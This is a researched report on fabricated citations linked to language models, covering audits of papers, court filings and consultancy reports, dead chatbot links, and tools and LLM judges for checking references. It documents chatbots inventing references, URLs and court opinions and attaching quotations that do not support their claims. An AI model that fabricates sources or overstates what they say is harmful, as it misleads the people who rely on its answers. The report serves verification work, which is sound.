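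Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, because a reference with a real title and invented authors passes their test. An invented title can also pass if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it. But the method could overcount, since it attributes any rise in the rate of unmatched references after 2022 to language models. That rate would also rise if researchers began citing more papers that were too recent to be listed in the databases.

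The pattern of errors suggests that language models caused much of the rise. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more of these signs. The errors were also spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This is more consistent with authors accepting a few chatbot suggestions without checking them than with a handful of people posting entirely fake papers.

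Less experienced authors were more likely to cite works that don't exist. In the arXiv papers with hallucinated references, the last-named author had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last-named authors of similar papers. Larger teams made fewer of these errors, perhaps because more people read the reference list. The real researchers named in invented references tended to be prolific and highly cited, as one would expect if models recall famous names best.

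### Confirming fabricated references one by one

The other large audit covers only biomedicine. Maxim Topaz, who also led the 26-model test of biomedical references, published it with colleagues in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They scanned 2.5 million open-access papers that PubMed Central added between January 2023 and 18 February 2026.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software checked each reference that had a PubMed number. The software retrieved the PubMed record for that number and compared it with the title and other details given in the paper. If they didn't match, and further filters found no innocent explanation, it searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted the reference as fabricated if the work appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the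 work existed under another number. This report calls that kind of error a corrupted citation.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 for papers from January and early February 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two, but in a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 suited the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists.

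The software's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 were probably not fabricated. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

### Why the two counts disagree

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in one month, about twice as many as Topaz's team confirmed in just over three years. The real disagreement is even larger, because the fabrication rate was much lower early in those three years. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each. If 0.27% of these are hallucinated, 10,000 papers contain about 1,400 hallucinated references, about 27 times the 51 per 10,000 papers that Topaz's team found in the last quarter of 2025.

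| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz's team |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| Papers | A random 10%, scaled up to the whole archive | The whole open-access collection |
| References covered | All that appear to cite academic works | Only those with a PubMed number |
| What counts | The rise in unmatched titles since 2022 | Each reference that the software could find in no database |
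| Total | 8,140 | 4,046 |
| Per 10,000 papers, late 2025 | About 1,400 | 51 |

Sampling error explains little of the gap between the two teams' estimates. Their collections are similar in size, and a sample with hundreds of hallucinated references a month should give an estimate within roughly 20% of the true figure.

The rule excluding references without PubMed numbers probably matters much more. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists it among the audit's limitations. Of the 125.6 million references, 28.5 million (23%) had no PubMed number, so the team did not check them. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so a reference to it will often lack a number, unless the model made one up or software attached the wrong one. The audit may therefore have excluded most of the fabricated references before checking began.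 If all the fabricated references were in the excluded group, only about 1.2% of that group would have to be fabricated to produce Zhao and colleagues' rate.

Topaz's filters discard a suspicious reference if there may be an innocent explanation, while Zhao and colleagues count every unmatched reference above the baseline, whatever the reason.

A smaller audit suggests that the truth is between the two. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, the company Grounded AI ran its checking tool on just over 4,000 randomly chosen publications from 2025, which came from five large publishers and covered all subjects. *Nature*'s reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed to point to a work that doesn't exist. The suspicious references were real in 22, and the other 13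 remained unclear.

That is about 1.6% of publications, seven times the share that Topaz's team found for 2025. It is a minimum, because the tool also rated a few hundred other publications as having some risk of hallucinated citations, and nobody checked those by hand. Zhao and colleagues' estimate seems to imply a far higher share. If each affected paper had 1.4 fabricated references, the average in Topaz's audit, their rate of 1,400 per 10,000 papers would mean that almost one biomedical paper in ten was affected. Topaz's count is therefore best read as a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central could be several times too high.

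All the audits show that the problem grew quickly. Naddaf and Quill apply their rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 and estimate that more than 110,000 have invalid references. They call this a rough estimate, and the rate may be higher at smaller publishers, which have fewer resources for checking.

### Conference papers checked by hand

Two audits of computing conferences are much smaller, but people checked every suspicious reference before it counted.

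In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv but whose titles matched nothing in the databases. The researchers then searched for the cited works by hand and confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%.

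Nine out of ten flagged papers had no hallucinated reference. Only 5% of papers with one suspicious reference had a hallucinated one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, released in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) audited 113,588 references from computing education research papers published since 2021. Software and a first round of manual coding reduced these to 464 candidates, and repeated searches confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. At the field's Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. These numbers are small, and a single paper from another conference contained seven of the 30. However, all 14 papers date from 2025 or 2026, which supports Zhao and colleagues' view that the rise is new.

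Only 13 of the 30 references were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with a made-up author list and sometimes a wrong venue or year, so a check of titles alone would have accepted more than half of the 30. One of the 17 had the title of a well-known paper on AI code generation but credited it to three other prominent researchers in the field.

Many of the false alarms came from the publisher's own records. Among 828 references with suspicious author lists, 229 were correct in the PDF and wrong only in the publisher's database. In one record, the name "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". An automatic audit could easily attribute such errors to the authors.

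| Audit | Papers covered | Share with a fabricated or hallucinated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team | Biomedical, open access | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | At least 1.6% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education symposium | 2.3% in 2026 |

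The higher rates for computing may reflect heavier use of AI in that field, but the studies' definitions differ too. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference if a similar paper existed but at least two important details, such as the authors and page numbers, were wrong.

### What moderators and journals catch

arXiv's moderators look for unsuitable papers but do not routinely check references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, a much higher share than in accepted ones. But the moderators reject only a minority of submissions, so an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references still passed moderation and appeared on the site.

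The team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions. Peer review and editing left 85.3% of the preprints' hallucinated references in place. The figure for invented references could be somewhat lower if some of those counted as hallucinated were to real but obscure works, which an editor has no reason to remove.

Naddaf and Quill give a more favourable impression of journals. According to Grounded AI's chief executive, the company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch many of them. This can be consistent with the finding of Zhao and colleagues, who could trace only the preprints that a journal eventually published. If editors reject most manuscripts with many fake references but seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept, the tool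 will flag far fewer problems in published work, even though most errors in the accepted papers remain. The company also sells the tool, and the submissions it checked may have come from journals with unusually bad problems.

Some editors now check for fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and she does not let those authors resubmit. For the 2026 edition of ICLR, a machine learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 of them, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for manual checks. The organisers rejected every manuscript in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference but would not say how many they rejected.

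Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references when Topaz's team did the audit. They had acted on about 45 papers, although some of the others were only weeks old.

The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and gave an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said the citation came from a language model's suggestion. Cabanac reported the error in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. He does not work on dentistry and might never have seen the paper without the alert.

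arXiv has chosen a stronger deterrent. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, as Research Information reported. The site requires "incontrovertible evidence", and CERN Courier (2026) gives hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model as examples. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* records doubts that it can enforce the rule.

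Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties. They found that Google Scholar had an entry for a non-existent paper, which other papers had cited. An author could copy such an entry and end up with a fake reference without using a chatbot. The error would show that the author had not opened the source, but not that they had used AI output without checking it.

### Court filings

Courts leave an unusually clear record of fabricated citations because a judge who discovers an invented case often describes it in a written decision. The best-known collection of these decisions is *AI Hallucination Cases*, by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, but he makes exceptions for some decisions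 in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call.

The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. Charlotin attributes this mainly to better AI models and tools.

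The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because Charlotin adds some decisions long after their date. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases in Charlotin's list on 12 October, so Charlotin must have added about 150 in the next six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must date from earlier quarters. A fall in decisions also reflects what people filed weeks or months earlier.

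Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most cases involve people without a lawyer. Of the 1,492 American entries, Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Some entries record only a warning from the judge, not a punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers (20%). Among the 158 that list a sum of money, the median was $3,000, counting both fines and orders to pay an opponent's legal costs.

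The most famous case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers opposed an airline's request to dismiss an injury claim, citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

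Later penalties have often been heavier. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said they might have received a lesser sanction if they had admitted using AI when they tried to correct the errors. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute removed a California lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

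Some courts have also changed their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new requirement to verify in filings that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Another American appeals court considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many invented cases they remove before filing. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

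### Reports by firms and governments

No equivalent of PubMed or court records exists for reports by consulting firms and governments, so the evidence on fabricated citations in them comes from individual cases that outsiders happened to find.

In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report on the welfare compliance system to the Australian government, which paid about A$440,000 for it. A university researcher noticed references to academic works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had agreed to refund part of the fee. The corrected version removed the false material and disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

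In June 2026, Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (2026) described similar problems in a report by KPMG, another of the largest consulting firms. In the article, GPTZero warns that hallucinated citations are becoming more common. GPTZero sells tools that detect them, so it benefits from the publicity.

Zhao and colleagues mention a prominent American government report on children's health that contained fake citations, which officials played down. They suspect that such errors are more common in policy and business documents than in science, because there is no index to check them against. That is plausible, but nobody has audited a random sample of consulting or government reports, and the known cases may come mainly from the firms that attract the most scrutiny.

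### Causes, and errors that audits miss

An auditor who finds a fabricated reference usually can't tell how it got there. Topaz's team lists careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as possible sources. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers from 2025 that together had 15 fabricated references, on subjects such as gene editing and AI-guided vaccines. The team considers this pattern consistent with a paper mill. A paper mill can also use a chatbot, so the pattern doesn't rule out AI.

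Court records are only slightly better at identifying the AI tool. Of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, only 117 name a tool, and most list it as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common, but some entries name products made for lawyers. The figures can't show which tool is safest, because they don't show how many lawyers use each one.

These audits of papers also don't count unsupported citations, which an auditor could find only by reading the cited works. Zhao and colleagues believe such citations are more common than invented ones. Courts catch some unsupported citations because opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to read the cited cases. Charlotin lists seven misrepresentations of case law in *Mata v. Avianca*, alongside the invented decisions.

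An audit of unsupported citations in papers would also need a baseline from before chatbots. Denny and colleagues describe a 2021 study of papers about pass rates in programming courses, which found that authors did not always accurately represent the conclusions of the papers they cited.

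## Checking whether a cited source exists

The analyst can check most references in a few minutes with free tools, without reading the sources. Each step catches some bad references and misses others, so all of them are worth doing.

1. Open the identifier, if there is one, and compare the title on the page with the title in the reference.
2. Search for the exact title in quotation marks. Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and OpenAlex, a free index of academic work, are good for articles. A library catalogue is better for books.
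3. Compare the authors, year and journal in the record with those in the reference.
4. If the search finds nothing, look through the journal issue, the conference proceedings or the publisher's own list.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code that leads nowhere or to an unrelated paper | An invented reference that carries a real paper's code, or no code |
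| Exact title | An invented title, such as the one by Harrow and Lindqvist | A real title with invented authors |
| Authors, year and journal | A corrupted citation, such as Okafor and Bryant (2018) | An error that the index itself contains |
| Issue or publisher's list | An invented article in a real journal | A report or internal document that no list includes |

A wrong identifier doesn't prove that a reference is fake. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked models with web search for the records of real papers, the models got the DOI right 75.5% of the time and left it out 16% of the time. About 8% of the time, they gave a wrong DOI for a paper that exists.

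A correct identifier doesn't prove that a reference is real. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found two fabricated references that carried the preprint number of a real work on the same subject but had invented authors and an altered title or venue.

A title search can return a nonexistent paper or miss a real one. The audits found that Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Xu and colleagues describe one, on detecting tampered computer chips, that is missing from its journal's archives. They also found 16 conference papers that cite a real paper, "AugMix", under a wrong title, which probably came from the "cite" button on a conference website. If an exact title search fails, searching for the first author's name with two or three words from the title may still find the paper.

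Wrong authors are usually a better sign of an invented reference than a wrong year or journal. More than half of the invented references that Denny and colleagues confirmed had a real title and at least some made-up authors. A different year may only mean that the reference is to another version of the paper. In Rao and Callison-Burch's initial sample, 45% of the quantum computing papers existed both as a preprint and as a journal article.

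### Works that no index lists

No single index covers every field. DBLP, an index of computing research, had 87% of the AI papers in Rao and Callison-Burch's initial sample but only 9% of the quantum computing papers. Those were all articles or conference papers, but the analyst's subject also depends on reports by water companies and regulators, which academic indexes often leave out. Someone checking a report can look on the website of the organisation that issued it and, if it isn't there, write to the organisation and ask.

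If you can't find the source, the reference is unverified, but not necessarily fabricated. The difference matters a great deal to an editor who is about to accuse an author of inventing the source, but hardly at all to an analyst writing a board paper, who can't use a source that nobody can open.

### Dead links and invented links

Chatbots that search the web often cite links instead of full references. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues used their Wayback Machine test to measure how many of these links fail. Their software requests each page and looks for an archived copy if the server returns an error or doesn't respond. A dead link counts as stale if there is an archived copy, and as hallucinated if there is no copy from any date. They did not count pages that refused access, because most of these belonged to publishers that block automated visitors.

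They applied the test to the answers of ten models to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, and between 3% and 13% had no archived copy. These are five of the ten:

| Model | Links | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
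| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Of the links from the two deep research agents, 10.7% had no archived copy, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent did better than the average for ordinary search, so the difference reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research in general. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per question, so a typical report contained about 15 that probably never worked.

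None of the dead links from GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models had an archived copy. If the models had copied their links from search results, a few of the dead ones should have led to pages that once existed. The models may have written some addresses from memory, although this is based on only about 110 dead links in total.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the 168,021 links in their answers were dead. The share was 6% in engineering and technology, the field closest to the analyst's, and 11% in theology. Claude's answers on medicine had the highest share, at 17%.

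The true share of hallucinated links could be higher or lower than the figures Rao and colleagues published, although they call those figures a lower bound. The figures count real pages that the archive never saved as hallucinated, which makes them too high, and nobody measured how many such pages there were. Leaving out unclear cases lowers the figures, but probably not by much. When the researchers opened 600 unclear links in an ordinary browser, 89% led to a working page or to a site that blocked access, and only 11% were dead.

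The ten models in the main test are also old, dating from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to do better. In the test by Onweller and colleagues described earlier, at least 94% of the links from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 worked, though that test used different questions.

### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their test into a small program called urlhealth, which a model can use while it writes. The program labels a link as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown, and the model can then replace a bad link and check again. Three models used it on 435 of the experts' questions.

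| Model | Dead links without urlhealth | Dead links with urlhealth | Links the program couldn't classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The result is less impressive than "under 1%" suggests because of the unclassified links in the last column. If about one in ten of them was dead, as in the browser check, the real share of dead links after correction would be roughly 1% to 3%. That would still be a large improvement for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and a smaller one for Claude.

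The model also has to act on the program's results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the checks but kept proposing links the program had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds. In the end, 7.5% of its links were still dead.

### How well automated checkers work

Several free tools can look up a whole reference list automatically. *CheckIfExist* (2026), for example, describes one that searches Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar within seconds. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five such tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these references, 71 were sound and 33 had a problem, such as a wrong title, wrong authors or a DOI that didn't work.

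| Tool | Problems caught, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The tools that caught nearly everything also flagged about half the sound references. HalRef did no better than random flagging, since 32% of all references had a problem. The comparison is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document. It is also a little unfair to two of the tools, because HalRef is designed for papers in one conference's layout and HalluCiteChecker searches only computing and preprint databases.

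Many false alarms come from software misreading a PDF before the search starts. İlter first reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. He then repeated the audit using the papers' source files and found that none of the 939 suspicious citations was fabricated. One mistake was that his software had read the text after a DOI as part of the DOI. The second audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. It is therefore safer to give a checker the reference list as text or a bibliography file than as a PDF.

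Misses are harder to measure, because researchers need a set of references that they know to be fake. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on 100 fabricated references from papers at a machine learning conference. It labelled 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial matches, and passed 6 as real. This result probably overstates how well the tool catches fakes, because another company's automated checker had found all 100, so the set excludes any fake that no software can detect. They also tested no real references, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

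The tool's formula shows how a bad reference can pass. It compares the reference with the closest real paper and gives 60% of the score to the title, 25% to the authors and 15% to the journal. A score of 80 or more counts as verified. Okafor and Bryant (2018) has the right title, one of the two authors and, let us suppose, the right journal, so it scores

0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.15 × 100 = 87.5

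and passes, because the year doesn't count. If both authors were invented, the score would be 75, a partial match. Neralla and colleagues found that the authors gave most fakes away, while many of the titles closely resembled real ones. İlter had less luck with automatic comparison of authors, which flagged only two of nine fabricated references that borrowed from a real work.

Raising the pass mark lets fewer invented references through but flags more real ones. Naser had a model with web search check samples of the references his software had scored. All 75 of those scoring 80 or more were real, as were 71 of the 75 scoring between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 scoring lower. If these shares held across all 69,557 references, about 60% of those flagged with a pass mark of 80 would be to real works, though often with wrong details. With a pass mark of 65, only about 11% would be, but about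 8% of the invented references would pass.

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for looking it up. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. The most accurate model, ERNIE, reached 56% by calling almost every reference invalid. As in the researchers' other experiment, some models may not have searched the web, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

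Repeating the original request can help identify references that don't exist. In Naser's audit, 29% of the references that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real work, compared with 89% of those it gave at least twice. Comparing models also helped, since 17% of titles that only one model gave matched a real work, compared with 96% of those that at least three gave. Both methods favour well-known papers, and neither replaces looking up each reference.

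Software can also correct a reference instead of just flagging it. Rao and Callison-Burch had models write a record and then, in a separate step, revise it against the official one. The share of fully correct records rose from 51% to 78%, and only 0.8% of records got worse, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and revised in a single step.

### How often a flag is right

How far an analyst can trust a flag depends on both the checker's accuracy and the share of references that are fake. Suppose an analyst runs a checker on 10,000 references, and it catches 95% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flags 1.5% of the real ones.

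| | 1% fabricated | 20% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 1,900 |
| Real references | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | about 149 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 94% |
| Fabricated references that pass | 5 | 100 |

In general, if *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *d* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

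*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The first column resembles published papers. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found that usually less than 1% of the references at four leading computing conferences were hallucinated. The second column is closer to a list that a chatbot wrote from memory, like the lists in which GPT-4o invented 20% of the references. A flag is therefore strong evidence against a chatbot's reference but weak evidence against one in a published paper. At İlter's rate of 0.14%, only about 8% of the flags would be right.

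Real checkers may be less accurate than this invented one. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that a tool called bibtex-updater catches 82% of bad references, wrongly flags 5.1% of good ones, and gives no verdict on about one entry in eight. At those rates, 14% of its flags would be correct if 1% of the references were fabricated, and 80% would be correct if 20% were fabricated. These figures may overstate the tool's accuracy, because the tool and the test were developed together.

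Xu and colleagues used software to check 2.2 million citations in conference papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing the flags by hand. They found that 1,301 of the flagged citations were valid, 490 were to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. The software had wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the citations it checked, yet 71% of its flags were false alarms. Zhao and colleagues avoided this manual review by counting only the rise in unmatched references since 2022.

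Russinovich and colleagues used RefChecker, the tool that flagged half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's comparison. The two results can both be right, because Russinovich and colleagues searched the web again for references the databases didn't settle, and counted only references whose works don't exist or whose author lists are largely wrong. Badalova and Mayr probably also counted the tool's warnings about smaller differences. Scanning a paper cost about four cents, so the main expense of an audit is the time people spend checking the flags.

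### What researchers say they check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, most of them in computing, and kept 94 responses. Rao and colleagues summarise the results as a "verification gap", in which 87% claim to always verify AI citations, but 42% copy entries unchecked and 77% of reviewers don't check references thoroughly. The questions behind these figures are less directly comparable than this summary suggests.

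| Figure | What the survey asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | Do you still verify a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool? | 65 of 75 AI users said they always do |
| 42% | Have you ever copied a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it? | 39 of 94 had: 26 rarely and 13 often |
| 77% | Do you explicitly check the reference section when reviewing a paper? | 23 of 30 reviewers did not do so carefully: 18 skim it and 5 don't check it |

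The first two figures are compatible because the second question isn't about AI. Someone who checks every chatbot reference could still once have copied an entry from Google Scholar without checking it. The 87% is probably too high, though, because people tend to overstate how careful they are, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The figure for reviewers comes from only 30 people, so it could easily be off by 15 points. Only two of the 30 said they frequently open a DOI link to see whether a paper exists, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

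In the survey, 48 of 84 people also said they verify every time that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it. No lookup can do this. For example, Okafor and Brandt (2016) would pass every check in this section, although the paper contains nothing about pipe bursts.

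## Checking whether the source supports the answer

The analyst can check whether a source supports a statement by asking the chatbot for the exact passage, having a model judge each claim, repeating the question, trying a second model, or reading the source themselves. Researchers have tested all of these methods, and none catches every error.

### Asking for the exact words

The analyst asks the model for the exact sentence that supports each statement, with its page number, then searches the report for five or six consecutive words from that sentence. If the words appear, the analyst compares every part of the statement with the sentence and reads the paragraphs on either side.

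A failed search doesn't prove that the chatbot invented the quotation. *GRACE* (2026), a test on Canadian law, found that one model often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between them. Both parts were genuine, but a search for the whole quotation would have failed. It is safer to search for each part separately.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how well models supply such quotations. They gave 14 models 222 clinical questions, along with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked that the quotations were genuine, and an LLM judge decided whether they supported the whole claim. These are the results for five of the models, as shares of all their claims:

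| Model | Genuine quotation attached | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported after a search for more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models copied text accurately, so a reader who finds the quotation in the document still needs to check that it supports the claim. The most common fault was a claim that included a detail missing from the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended daily low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the sentence it quoted gave only the drug and the dose. Less often, a model overstated the strength of a recommendation or extended it to more patients than the document did.

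The last column shows that the guidelines did support many of these claims, and the model had just quoted too little. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotations must support every point of a claim, most models improved. A user can add the same instruction.

A quotation can also match the claim and still mislead. Suppose the chatbot tells the analyst that lower pressure caused no supply problems in the pilot district, and accurately quotes that finding from the water report. The next sentence of the report adds that the district has no buildings over three storeys, so the finding may not apply to a city with tower blocks. The judge used by Zhang and colleagues would have passed this claim, because it was given only the question, the claim and the quotation.

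A reader who checked the surrounding paragraphs would find that limit, but would miss both the definition on page 4 that restricts the pressure cut to night-time and the exemption for Northfield on page 90.

### Having a model judge each claim

An LLM judge gets one claim at a time, with the passage that is supposed to support it, then chooses a label such as "partly supported" and gives a reason.

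Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with people by Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human graders marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and agreed on 88.3% of them. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers and the human graders accepted 72.0%, so they would agree by chance on 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or about 55.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.

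Other judges did slightly better. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' trial scored 0.86 and 0.81 against two human annotators, who scored 0.85 against each other. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports 0.79 to 0.88 for five kinds of judgment about citations, and *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports 0.82 for citations in Chinese legal reports. So a judge can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on ordinary material.

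A judge can be more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. In *Beyond Case Law*, only 1.4% of the answers that the judge accepted were wrong, but 28% of those it rejected were right. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can also cancel out in the total. In Saeed and Razniewski's sample of 99 claims, the judge marked 33 as confirmed and the human annotator marked 37, although they disagreed on some individual claims. Similar totals are good enough for estimating a model's overall accuracy, but the analyst needs the right verdict on each claim.

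Judges do much worse when the source is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations in which Verma had substituted an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number within the same case, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. These are some of the results for wrong pages in court opinions:

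| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter instructions | Sound citations flagged, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 12% | 69% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 12% | 78% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 52% | 5% |

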